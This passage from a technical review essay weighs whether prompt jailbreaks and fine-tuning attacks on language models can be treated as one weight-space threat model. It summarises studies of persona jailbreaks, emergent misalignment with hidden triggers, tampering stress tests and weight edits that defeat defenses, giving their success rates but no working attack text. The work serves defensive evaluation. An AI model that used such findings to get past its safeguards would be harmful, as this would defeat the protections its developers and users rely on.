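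A large basin would be less useful if a model could not learn anything new while staying inside it. Chen and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem for larger models. These have more weights and, in their measurements, larger basins, so they should be able to learn more without leaving them. This expectation is based on general results in learning theory about how capacity grows with the number of weights and how far they are allowed to move.

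### What a defender would gain

The most obvious gain would be a single quantity to measure. Developers now have success rates for dozens of attacks, and these rates depend on the judge and the number of attempts. A safe radius would let them compare two versions of a model directly, as long as both radii use the same norm, the same set of weights and the same definition of safety.

The radius would also give training a target. A developer who trains against known jailbreaks has to keep adding new ones, which may not resemble earlier ones. As with images, training a model to be safe within a bound does not require a list of known attacks, and if the premises hold, the protection extends to new prompts.

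A single threat model based on distance also covers attackers who combine methods, for instance by fine-tuning a model slightly and then jailbreaking the result. Separate threat models can miss this, because each attack may be harmless alone. If a model is safe within a radius of 5 and a customer's fine-tuning moves it by 2, every model within 3 of the new weights is within 5 of the old ones, so the customer's model is still safe within a radius of 3. A company that sells fine-tuning could cap how far customers move the weights and know how much protection against prompt attacks remained.

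### Why shared directions matter

The argument doesn't strictly require prompts and fine-tuning to change a model in similar ways, because if every direction is safe up to the radius, it doesn't matter which ones the attacks use. But Chen and colleagues found that even a very small step in the worst direction ruined the models they tested. Safety in every direction may therefore be impossible, and a defender may have to protect only the directions that attacks actually take. If prompts and fine-tuning push a model in the same directions, protecting against one should also protect against the other.

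Similar behavior alone doesn't show that prompt attacks and fine-tuning change a model in the same way, because two models can give the same harmful answer for different internal reasons.

### Examples in a prompt and examples in training

Some of the best behavioral evidence concerns personas, the characters that a model can play. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of inducing a persona in Llama-3.1-8B. One puts up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, and the other steers the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The personas included psychopathy and narcissism, and the test consisted of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement.

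The two methods combined in a simple way. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and to a good approximation

log-odds of the persona = starting value + effect of steering + effect of examples.

Suppose the log-odds of a behavior start at −4, a probability of 1.8%. Examples that add 3 raise the probability to 27% alone, steering that adds 2 raises it to 12% alone, and the two together raise it to 73%. So two interventions that each leave the behavior unlikely can make it likely when combined. On held-out data, the additive model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. But steering changes activations, not weights, so the result doesn't yet connect prompts to fine-tuning.

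*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, examines that connection. It builds on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated topics. In a related effect, fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a historical figure makes it adopt that figure's views. Berczi, Kim and colleagues instead put such facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace and favorite music, in the prompt. They varied the number of facts and, for each number, asked the model five questions about its identity and five unrelated questions about its values, 20 times each.

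With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 was less affected, scoring 70 to 80 even after many facts.

Two further experiments resemble fine-tuning. When Berczi and colleagues marked the Hitler facts with a tag and mixed them with untagged answers from an ordinary assistant, the model took on the persona mainly when the question carried the tag. Fine-tuning can create the same kind of hidden trigger. The researchers also tried to undo fine-tuning with a prompt. After two passes of training on the facts, ordinary assistant answers in the prompt recovered 68% of the alignment GPT-4.1 had lost, but after five passes they recovered only 14%.

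Berczi and colleagues interpret this as prompts and fine-tuning adding to the same log-odds. The fading effect of the prompt fits this interpretation, since more training would leave more for the prompt to cancel. Other results fit less well. Researchers had previously produced such effects by fine-tuning on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, but putting as many as 90 examples from these lists in the prompt caused essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only bring out a persona that the model already knows well. If so, fine-tuning can produce behaviors that prompts of this length don't. The experiments compare only the models' outputs, so they show that prompts and fine-tuning can have the same outcome. Berczi and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether both use the same direction inside the model.

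### Directions inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, come closest to finding a shared direction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many components, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million components, they picked those that became most active after training and tested the effect of steering the model along their directions.

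The most influential component, called the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. The change in its activity separated the misaligned models from the others without error. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. The same component is also strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the chain of thought of the reasoning model o3-mini sometimes included the names of personas from well-known jailbreaks.

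This is evidence of a shared direction, at least for persona jailbreaks. The steering experiments used the original model and fine-tuned models, not jailbroken ones, so the evidence doesn't establish how much of a jailbreak's effect depends on the component. The component is also only one of ten that strongly controlled misalignment, and different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten.

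In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of prompts more directly. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles and subtracted the average from that of the default assistant. A model's position along the resulting axis measures how assistant-like it currently is. Persona jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time on these models, while the same questions without a jailbreak drew harmful responses 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The researchers then set a minimum value along this axis and raised the activations to it whenever they fell below. On the two models where they tested this, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

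A substantial part of these jailbreaks' effect depends on one direction, but it is less clear whether fine-tuning attacks use it too. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work on "persona vectors", which found that training after pretraining can move a model's character along linear directions in its activations. But they did not test their own axis against a fine-tuning attack, and that axis is a different direction from Wang and colleagues' toxic persona. Lu and colleagues' results also cover only persona jailbreaks. Translated requests and strings of optimized nonsense may work differently.

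Direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning give mixed results. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) identifies what changed inside Qwen-2.5-7B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and reports that the main misalignment component had a cosine of about 0.17 with known persona directions. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions in a space of this size typically have, but the persona direction still accounts for only about 3% of the component's squared length.

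*Personality Vector* (2025) reports a much higher figure, a cosine above 0.90 in every layer between the activations of a Llama-3.1-8B model prompted to show a personality trait and those of a model fine-tuned to show it. This compares the whole activations instead of the shifts that prompting and fine-tuning caused, and most of an activation has nothing to do with personality. If the original activation has length 10 and the two methods move it by 2 in opposite directions, both at right angles to it, the results still have a cosine of 0.92.

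Even identical directions in activations wouldn't guarantee similar weight changes, because the inputs that trigger the changes matter too. If two rank-one changes add vectors with a cosine of 0.9 but are triggered by inputs with a cosine of 0.1, the changes themselves have a cosine of only 0.09. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* therefore works with the weights directly. Its method fine-tunes one model toward a behavior and another toward the opposite, then subtracts the second weight change from the first to get a direction for the behavior. Preliminary evidence suggests that updates that cause emergent misalignment resemble an "evil" direction found this way. Comparing that direction with a jailbreak's implicit patches would test the single threat model much better than comparing activations.

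### When a prompt takes the place of training

Inoculation prompting offers a different kind of evidence. A developer who has to train on data with an unwanted trait adds an instruction that requests the trait, then removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the model then shows less of the trait than if it had been trained on the same data without the instruction.

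In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts told it to always speak Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers then trained on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks and odd artistic tastes. A single instruction that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broader misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behavior. The instruction's content mattered, because a similarly worded one that didn't mention the flaw in the code had little effect.

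Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. This is plausible because, under the standard training loss, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.10. It falls because the prompt has already produced most of the increase in probability that training would otherwise produce by changing the weights.

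If that is right, instructions that bring out a trait more strongly should also inoculate better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper that is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with several instructions in each of four settings:

| Unwanted trait | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
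| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |

The prediction held fairly well, with some exceptions. On the coding task, none of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat, yet some of them inoculated it well. A worked example of cheating did not change Mixtral's behavior before training but still inoculated it.

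Prompts and training can substitute for each other, which matters for the single threat model. The similarity is again in the outcome, because the loss depends only on the model's output probabilities. A prompt can therefore reduce how much training changes the weights, whether or not it acts in the same direction as training would.

Tan and colleagues also found that other prompts could easily bring back the traits that inoculation had suppressed. Similarly, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tries to explain this through the relationship between the persona that the training prompt evokes and the model's default persona. An advocate of the single threat model could describe such a model as having moved toward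 the edge of its safe region, so that a small further push from a prompt moves it outside. Testing altered weights with plain requests can therefore miss a danger that appears only in certain contexts.

### Training against weight changes, testing on prompts

If protection carries over, a model trained to withstand harmful weight changes should also withstand jailbreaks better. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal tested something close to this prediction in *AntiDote*, using ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

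The adversary in AntiDote is a second neural network. It takes the model's activations on a harmful request as input and generates a low-rank weight change designed to make the model prefer the harmful answer. The defending model is then trained to prefer the safe answer with that change in place, and training alternates between the two networks. To protect general ability, the defender is also trained on ordinary tasks with the harmful change removed. Like implicit weight patches, the adversary's changes are low-rank and depend on the model's activations for a particular input, so AntiDote fits the theory better than training with random noise does.

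The method did well against fine-tuning. After training on data that was one-fifth harmful, standard Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of harmful requests. The rate was 9.8% with AntiDote and 13.5% with Booster, the strongest competing defense. AntiDote had the lowest rate on nine of the ten models. On the other, Aya Expanse 8B, Booster's rate was slightly lower, at 9.6% against AntiDote's 9.8%.

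Sanyal and colleagues also tested the models on 52 attacks and report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than other defenses. These attacks include jailbreak prompts, manipulation of activations and direct changes to the weights. The paper shows the result for each attack in a heat map but gives no average for prompts alone, so the 27.4% figure doesn't show how much of the gain is on prompts. AntiDote did especially well against role-playing and adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimized to break refusals. Booster and another defense, TAR, did slightly better than AntiDote when the prompt framed a request as hypothetical or hid it among harmless instructions.

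Sanyal and colleagues say these exceptions occur because such prompts mislead the adversary network by making the model's internal state look harmless. This explanation fits the design poorly, because the network produces attacks during training and doesn't screen prompts afterward. A simpler possibility is that hypothetical framing changes the model's computation in ways that the adversary's weight changes rarely reproduced.

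Some of the gain on prompts may also come from AntiDote repeatedly training the model to prefer safe answers when it receives harmful requests, which could strengthen refusals even without an adversary changing the weights. Separating the two effects would require a control model trained on the same preferences without the adversary, and a separate score for the prompt attacks.

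## The case for weight attacks as a stress test, without any equivalence

The stress test that Che and colleagues propose would work even if prompts and weight attacks affected the model's internals in completely different ways. It requires only that models that resist fine-tuning attacks generally also resist prompt attacks, including ones nobody has tried.

### Lower bounds and overloads

Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 jailbreaks on a model, and the best one works on 20% of harmful requests. The worst-case success rate, the highest that any prompt could reach, is then at least 20%, but it could be 25% or 95%. If S is the set of tested prompts and P the set of all prompts,

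highest success rate in S ≤ highest success rate in P.

More testing can raise the left side, but it never measures the gap between the two sides. Even one jailbreak's success rate may vary with context. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) keeps the request and the jailbreak fixed, varies the rest of the context, and concludes that a rate measured in the default state gives an incomplete picture.

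Similarly, engineers can't test a bridge under every combination of traffic and wind, but they can load it beyond anything they expect it to carry. If a bridge meant for 40 tonnes holds 60, it should hold 40. Fine-tuning can test a language model in the same way. Someone who can rewrite the weights has more freedom than someone who can only type, so if fine-tuning fails to extract a dangerous answer, a prompt will probably fail too. If fine-tuning succeeds, a prompt may still fail, just as a bridge that collapses under 60 tonnes may have been safe at 40.

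The analogy is imperfect because fine-tuning and prompting are different kinds of attack, while 60 tonnes differs from 40 only in amount. An attacker with no limits could overwrite all the weights with those of a harmful model, which would beat any prompt but reveal nothing about the original. A useful test therefore has to limit the fine-tuning, but a limited attack might do less than the best prompt, and only experiments can show whether it does.

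### Attacks on 65 checkpoints

Che and colleagues tested this mainly on unlearning, which is training meant to remove a model's knowledge of some subject. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with hazardous biology as the subject, and collected 65 checkpoints (saved versions of the model). They ran 11 attacks on each checkpoint. Five worked through the input, four using automated searches for effective text and one using a handwritten prompt. The other six were tampering attacks. Two perturbed the model's internal activations, one pruned the model by setting its least important weights to zero, and one fine-tuned it on harmless text. The last two fine-tuned it on biology text, one by changing all the weights and the other with LoRA, which uses less compute by training only small low-rank additions to the weights.

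An attack's score was the rise in accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge. For example, if accuracy is 30% before any attack, 38% with the best prompt and 60% after fine-tuning, the prompt's score is 8 points and the fine-tuning's score is 30 points.

On 64 of the 65 checkpoints, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a prompt attack, which only team members affiliated with the institute could see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 checkpoints. Fine-tuning also took far fewer passes through the model, a few dozen at most, compared with hundreds or thousands for the automated prompt searches.

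Che and colleagues then looked for patterns across the 11 attacks. Each checkpoint has one score per attack, and principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of those scores that capture most of the variation between checkpoints. Three sums captured 89% of it, which the researchers take as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

Part of the pattern has a more mundane explanation. An early checkpoint has lost little knowledge, so no attack can restore much, and all 11 scores will be low together whatever the mechanisms are. The analysis gave more weight to checkpoints where unlearning had worked better, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

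### A ceiling is not a prediction

Fine-tuning on biology text gave the best upper estimate, but success with prompt attacks correlated more reliably with milder tampering, namely perturbed activations, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text. An evaluator should therefore use a strong attack to get an upper estimate, and probably a mild one to find out which of two models is more vulnerable to prompts.

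Che and colleagues measured how much tampering adds to ordinary testing by trying to predict the success of the strongest input attack from the results of only a few attacks. They fitted linear regressions and tested them on checkpoints from an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, the best set of input attacks gave a correlation of 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks into the set raised it to 0.83.

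That is a modest gain, and it disappeared when the target was the average input attack instead of the strongest. The five input attacks were so similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, that they already predicted each other well. Che and colleagues therefore argue that the experiment understates the value of tampering, because a truly new prompt attack might not resemble the known ones. Such an attack might not resemble tampering either, however. With the institute's attack, the correlations were weaker, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still had a clear relationship with it. Tampering results on one set of biology questions also predicted little about results on a different set written by the institute.

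### How far the ordering holds

All 65 checkpoints descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, and many are successive snapshots of the same training run. The evidence is therefore closer to eight independent trials, one per unlearning method, than to 65. Che and colleagues warn against reading their p-values as formal tests.

Unlearning also differs from refusal because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, so a jailbreak only has to get it to comply. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine variants of the same Llama model, most of them trained to refuse. They added Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, to the five input attacks.

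| Models | Prompt attack | Fine-tuning did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 65 unlearning checkpoints | Best of five input attacks | 64 of 65 |
| 65 unlearning checkpoints | UK AI Security Institute's attack | 60 of 65 |
| 9 refusal models | Best of five input attacks | 8 of 9 |
| 9 refusal models | Cascade | Not in general |

The one exception among the refusal models was a variant trained to comply with everything, so it hardly counts against the ordering. Stronger evidence against it is that the tampering attacks did not generally outperform Cascade, the strongest prompt attack in the study, although their success did correlate with Cascade's. Che and colleagues point out that their attacks used a single turn. An attacker can also hold a conversation with a fine-tuned model, so a fairer comparison might restore the ordering, but the study didn't include one.

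No clear correlation appeared between tampering and success with ordinary jailbreaks, but nine models were too few to establish whether one predicts the other. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which is less impressive given that nine models can produce at most eight components. The researchers also tried many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with many examples, and attacks that translate the request, but left both out because neither worked in their setup. The ordering is therefore untested on many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt attack most naturally compared with fine-tuning.

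### Evidence from other models

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication on other model families. They attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with simple jailbreaks, with fine-tuning, and with fine-tuning on examples that contain a jailbreak. The jailbreaks alone had limited effect. For every model, fine-tuning on the jailbreak examples produced the most harmful result, often near the top of the scale. This supports the ordering beyond Llama, but only for fixed prompts, not for optimized or multi-turn attacks.

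Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts made stronger fine-tuning attacks, though they caution that they had few data points. The correlation is also across jailbreaks, whereas an evaluator needs one across models. It shows that a better prompt makes a better training set, but two models could still be equally easy to fine-tune and differ greatly in their resistance to prompts.

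A defense designed against the test can also make the estimate unreliable. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models hardened against fine-tuning, using methods that require no training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a defense called SEAM, plain requests succeeded at most 2% of the time on three benchmarks. A simple edit to the weights raised this to between 73% and 96%. An attack closer to a prompt, which writes the first words of the model's answer, reached only 6% to 10%.

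The comparison somewhat favors the weight edit, which counted as successful if any of 96 versions worked on a request, while the prompt-like attack had only one version. When Kuo and colleagues chose one version of the edit in advance, it still scored 58% and 84% on two benchmarks but only 8% on the third, slightly below the prompt-like attack. Even so, an evaluator who uses only fine-tuning can underestimate the danger from a model hardened against it. The same caution applies to AntiDote and other defenses that train against simulated weight changes. The upper estimate of the danger has to come from the most successful of several different weight attacks.

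In one case, the ordering seems to reverse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on hazardous biology from the training data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than earlier defenses had withstood. But the same models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

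The two tests used different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The attacker in the second test must also already have the dangerous passage, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could read it without the model. Still, the result shows that a prompt can exceed the ceiling set by fine-tuning when it supplies new information. Fine-tuning is a good way to bring out what a model already knows, so it should give a reasonable ceiling for prompts that do the same.

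### A test that nearly every model fails

The more conservative a test is, the less it distinguishes between models. Suppose the best known jailbreak works on 5% of requests with model A and 60% with model B, while fine-tuning makes both comply with 90%. A is clearly the better choice for a company that keeps its weights private and sells access only through prompts, but the two models' fine-tuning scores are identical.

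TamperBench reports a similar result. Among its undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7B had harmfulness scores of 0.31 and 0.64 before tampering. After tampering, the worst score for each model in the group was between 0.86 and 0.90, so the attacks erased a large difference in how the two versions respond to plain requests.

One remedy is a lighter load. Hossain and colleagues repeated part of their study with a weakened fine-tuning attack that used fewer steps and mostly harmless data. On Qwen3-8B, the Booster defense cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, while on the Llama-3-8B base model it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82. The weaker attack separates models, but it gives up the claim to be a worst case. (The researchers had also tuned the defenses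 against the weakened attack, which flatters them.)

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) instead measure how a model deteriorates throughout an attack. At regular intervals, they multiply the share of hazardous questions the model gets wrong by its average accuracy on general tests, then compute the area under the resulting curve. A model that misses 60% of the hazardous questions and answers 50% of the general ones correctly scores 0.30 at that point. Multiplying the two penalizes models that fail hazardous questions because they have lost their general abilities. Llama 3 8B with the TAR defense came last of 11 models for this reason, at 0.145, while Phi-3 Mini came first at 0.358.

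These scores rank the models, but not very precisely. Each test had 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the models ranked second to fifth were only 0.018 apart. More seriously, neither benchmark compared its scores with the models' resistance to prompt attacks. A model could rank high because it takes longer to fine-tune, which may have no bearing on jailbreaks.

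Models can also be ranked by susceptibility to jailbreaks without weight attacks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) predict a model's susceptibility by comparing its behavior with that of models already tested. Across 82 models from 24 providers, they detected susceptible ones with a score of 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect, using about 98% fewer queries than a full evaluation. This method is probably better than a weight attack for deciding which of two models is easier to jailbreak today, but it relies on earlier jailbreak results, so it can't replace a stress test for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

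### Weight attacks in release decisions

Developers already alter a model's weights to judge its risk, though mostly to find out what it can do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's threshold for high capability, and this contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so fine-tuning is an actual threat here, not a proxy for one. Yet Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in their review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

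The practice also extends to models with private weights. Anthropic tested whether a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, which lacked the training to refuse harmful requests, could run an influence campaign. It was well below the level needed to run one autonomously. This works as an overload test because if the model can't do the task even when it doesn't refuse, a jailbreak that only stops it from refusing won't help.

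This reasoning fits what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case. Such a case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use because the model lacks a dangerous skill. The stress test is strongest for this kind of case, with the exception O'Brien and colleagues found for prompts that supply the relevant information.

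Once a model does have the skill, its developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold. A fine-tuning score is much less useful for that argument because it is high for nearly every model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that the field has no systematic way to turn safeguard tests into risk estimates. No published study shows how to convert a harmfulness score after fine-tuning into the probability that somebody will find a working jailbreak, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance.

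## The case that the framing misleads

A critic can accept the context-to-weights theorem and the use of weight attacks as a stress test, and still think that a weight neighborhood is a poor description of what prompts do. Each of the five main objections has a reasonable reply, though accepting some of these replies means giving up part of what made the single threat model attractive. The fifth objection is that attackers who write prompts and attackers who change weights have different powers and call for different defenses. Studies of what the attacks do inside a model help to test this objection.

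### One weight change or many

The neighborhood statement fixes one weight change and has the altered model write whole answers. With x for a request, it reads:

for every Δ of size at most r and every x, the answer that θ + Δ writes to x is safe.

A prompt instead gives a different patch for each token. To cover prompts through the theorem, a developer needs a stronger property:

for every x and every sequence Δ₁, Δ₂, …, Δ_T of changes of size at most r, the answer is safe when θ + Δ₁ writes the first token, θ + Δ₂ the second, and so on.

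This property implies the original one, because a sequence may repeat the same Δ, but the original doesn't imply this one. Suppose a harmful answer needs an agreeable opening followed by dangerous content. One altered model opens agreeably 90% of the time but continues with dangerous content in only 0.1% of those cases. Another opens agreeably only 0.1% of the time but continues with dangerous content in 90% of those cases. Each model alone produces a harmful answer with probability 0.09%. If the first writes the opening and the second writes the rest, the probability is 81%.

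Goldwaser and colleagues call their framework "a descriptive lens" on the effect of context on each token, and note that it doesn't immediately yield "a global update that absorbs the context for every query". They also warn against reusing one token's patches while the model generates text freely, because each new token has its own attention values.

An advocate can narrow the gap by combining a static patch M with a small correction for each token. If a token has the vector a and needs the correction b, the static patch supplies Ma, and the smallest patch that supplies the rest has norm

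‖b − Ma‖ / ‖a‖.

In the earlier two-by-two example, the static patch has norm 1.41 and gives the token a = (0.6, 0.8) the correction (0.72, 0.20). If the context called for (0.90, 0.10), the remainder has norm 0.21. Without the static patch, the developer would need the model to be safe under any sequence of changes of norm up to 1.22, the norm of the largest single-token patch in the example. With it, the model must be safe under one fixed change of up to 1.41 plus token-by-token changes of up to 0.21, which leaves much less room to switch between models. Separating out a static patch helps only if it fits well, and the experiments with made-up dictionaries suggest that long, detailed prompts would leave large remainders.

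The other reply is to require safety at every token, as advocates already propose. In the example of the agreeable opening, a tester would catch the second model this way only by supplying the opening and checking what comes next. So anyone who tests altered models for this purpose should also test them on partly written answers.

The sequence property is also stricter than it needs to be for resistance to prompts, because it covers any combination of patches, whereas the patches in a real sequence all come from the same text.

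### When the request disappears into the weights

In the experiments of Goldwaser and colleagues, the patches absorb the whole prompt and the answer so far. If an evaluator did the same with a jailbreak, the altered model would write a harmful answer without being given a request. But whether an answer is acceptable often depends on the request. A translation of a threatening letter is a good answer if the request comes from a detective who has received the letter, but a bad one if it comes from somebody who wants to send it. A judge who sees only the translation can't tell whether it was a good answer.

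Treating a prompt as a weight change can also make harmless behavior look dangerous. A user who pastes in a dangerous passage and asks the model to correct the spelling learns nothing new. But once the patches have absorbed the prompt, the altered model appears to write the passage unprompted. A radius large enough to cover every whole prompt would include many cases like this, so hardly any useful model could count as safe.

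The reply is to absorb only the attack into the weights, as the theorem of Dherin and colleagues allows, and leave the plain request in the prompt so a judge can compare it with the answer. If attack text surrounds the request, one can absorb the text before it and then the text after it. This works well for long lists of examples, persona descriptions and adversarial suffixes.

The framing works less well when the attack rewrites the request, for instance by translating it or presenting it as code, because no separate block of the prompt contains the attack. The formula can still be applied, since it needs only two attention outputs for the same current token. One can come from a plain version of the request and the other from the disguised version, and the patch then represents the effect of the disguise. But somebody has to write the plain version, and different wordings give different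 patches. A conversation whose harmful purpose emerges over many turns may not have an obvious plain version.

### Useful instructions are weight changes too

A small perturbation that changes an image classifier's label has caused a mistake, but a prompt is supposed to change what a language model does. The formula of Dherin and colleagues holds for any prompt, harmful or not. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly describes fine-tuning, LoRA and activation steering as changes to a layer's weight matrix and bias. The equations are the same whether the change makes the model polite or dangerous. A model that behaved identically under every weight change in a neighborhood covering all prompts would ignore its instructions.

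An advocate can answer that only refusal has to stay constant. If H is a set of harmful requests, the requirement becomes

for every Δ of size at most r and every x in H, θ + Δ refuses x,

with no condition on other requests. Chen and colleagues already measure safety separately from mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and they find basins of different sizes for different abilities. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B briefly on harmful examples, its refusals collapsed while its other scores stayed intact. Refusal can therefore change while everything else stays the same. The reply needs the opposite, that everything else can change while refusal stays the same.

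Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that a model's ability to produce harmful answers can be separated from its general ability. They looked for weights that help a model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, removing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (about 40,000 to 80,000 in the 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful answers and preserved most general ability. The separation was imperfect. Instruction following suffered most, and the altered models refused more harmless requests for financial advice.

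A harder problem is that some instructions should change what a model refuses. A hospital might tell a model that its users are pharmacists, which makes questions about lethal doses reasonable. An attacker can write the same sentence and produce the same patches, so no measure of distance can distinguish the two. The requirement therefore makes sense only for requests that no context would justify. That guarantee is narrower, but it would probably cover many of the requests that developers worry about most.

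### The same function at different distances

Distances between weights also depend on how a developer happens to write the network down. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output,

f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x),

and start with w₁ = w₂ = 1, so that f(1) = 1. Suppose the network counts as safe while f(1) is above 0.5. The smallest change that makes it unsafe reduces both weights to about 0.71, and has length 0.41.

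Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but reducing w₂ from 0.1 to 0.05 is now enough to make the network unsafe. The safe radius has shrunk from 0.41 to about 0.05. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out that any positive factor works in place of 10, which gives infinitely many equivalent networks.

Current language models have the same freedom. In the feed-forward networks of Gemma and Llama, one of the two parallel matrices enters the computation linearly, so a developer can multiply it by 10 and divide the network's last matrix by 10 without changing the output. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes another symmetry, in which reordering the hidden units moves the weights a long way without changing the function. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory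 and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that transformers have even more such symmetries.

A developer could therefore report a safe radius eight times as large without making the model any safer. This weakens the case for using the radius to compare models, even if both radii use the same norm and cover the same weights. The size of a prompt's patch also depends on the scale of the weights, because the formula contains W and the patch grows tenfold when W does. Goldwaser and colleagues note that even for fixed weights, infinitely many updates reproduce the effect of the same context. They chose theirs to have rank one, to spread over many layers and to rely on matrices more than on vectors, but other choices would give patches of different sizes.

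The usual remedy is to divide the change in each layer by that layer's norm. In both versions of the small network, the smallest unsafe change then removes about 29% of each weight, so the radius is 0.41 in both. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) warns that rescaling individual neurons can still change measures designed to resist rescaling. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, each with incoming weights of length 1. A change of length 0.5 to the second unit is 35% of the layer's norm. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 lowers that share to 5%.

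*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) takes the more thorough approach of treating all equivalent networks as a single point. This removes the ambiguity for the symmetries included in the analysis, but a transformer has many symmetries.

A radius that depends on how the network is written can still be correct. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) makes this point about a published formula that converts the curvature of a classifier's loss into a robustness radius. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the radius but not the predictions. Even a standard way of writing the classifier, with one class's weights set to zero, doubles the curvature estimate on average. This makes the radius arbitrary. The radius is also wrong, but only because the derivation omits a term. In Opazo's counterexample, the loss rises more than 210 times as much as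 the formula allows.

The same distinction applies to weight neighborhoods. A proof that every change within 0.05 is safe would be valid for one particular file of weights. That may be enough for a company that wants to cap how far customers can fine-tune that file, but not for deciding which of two models is safer.

### Attackers with different powers

The mathematics treats a prompt and a fine-tuning run as the same kind of object, but the people behind them are in very different positions:

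| | Attacker with prompts | Attacker with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A chat window or programming interface | The weights, or a way to change them |
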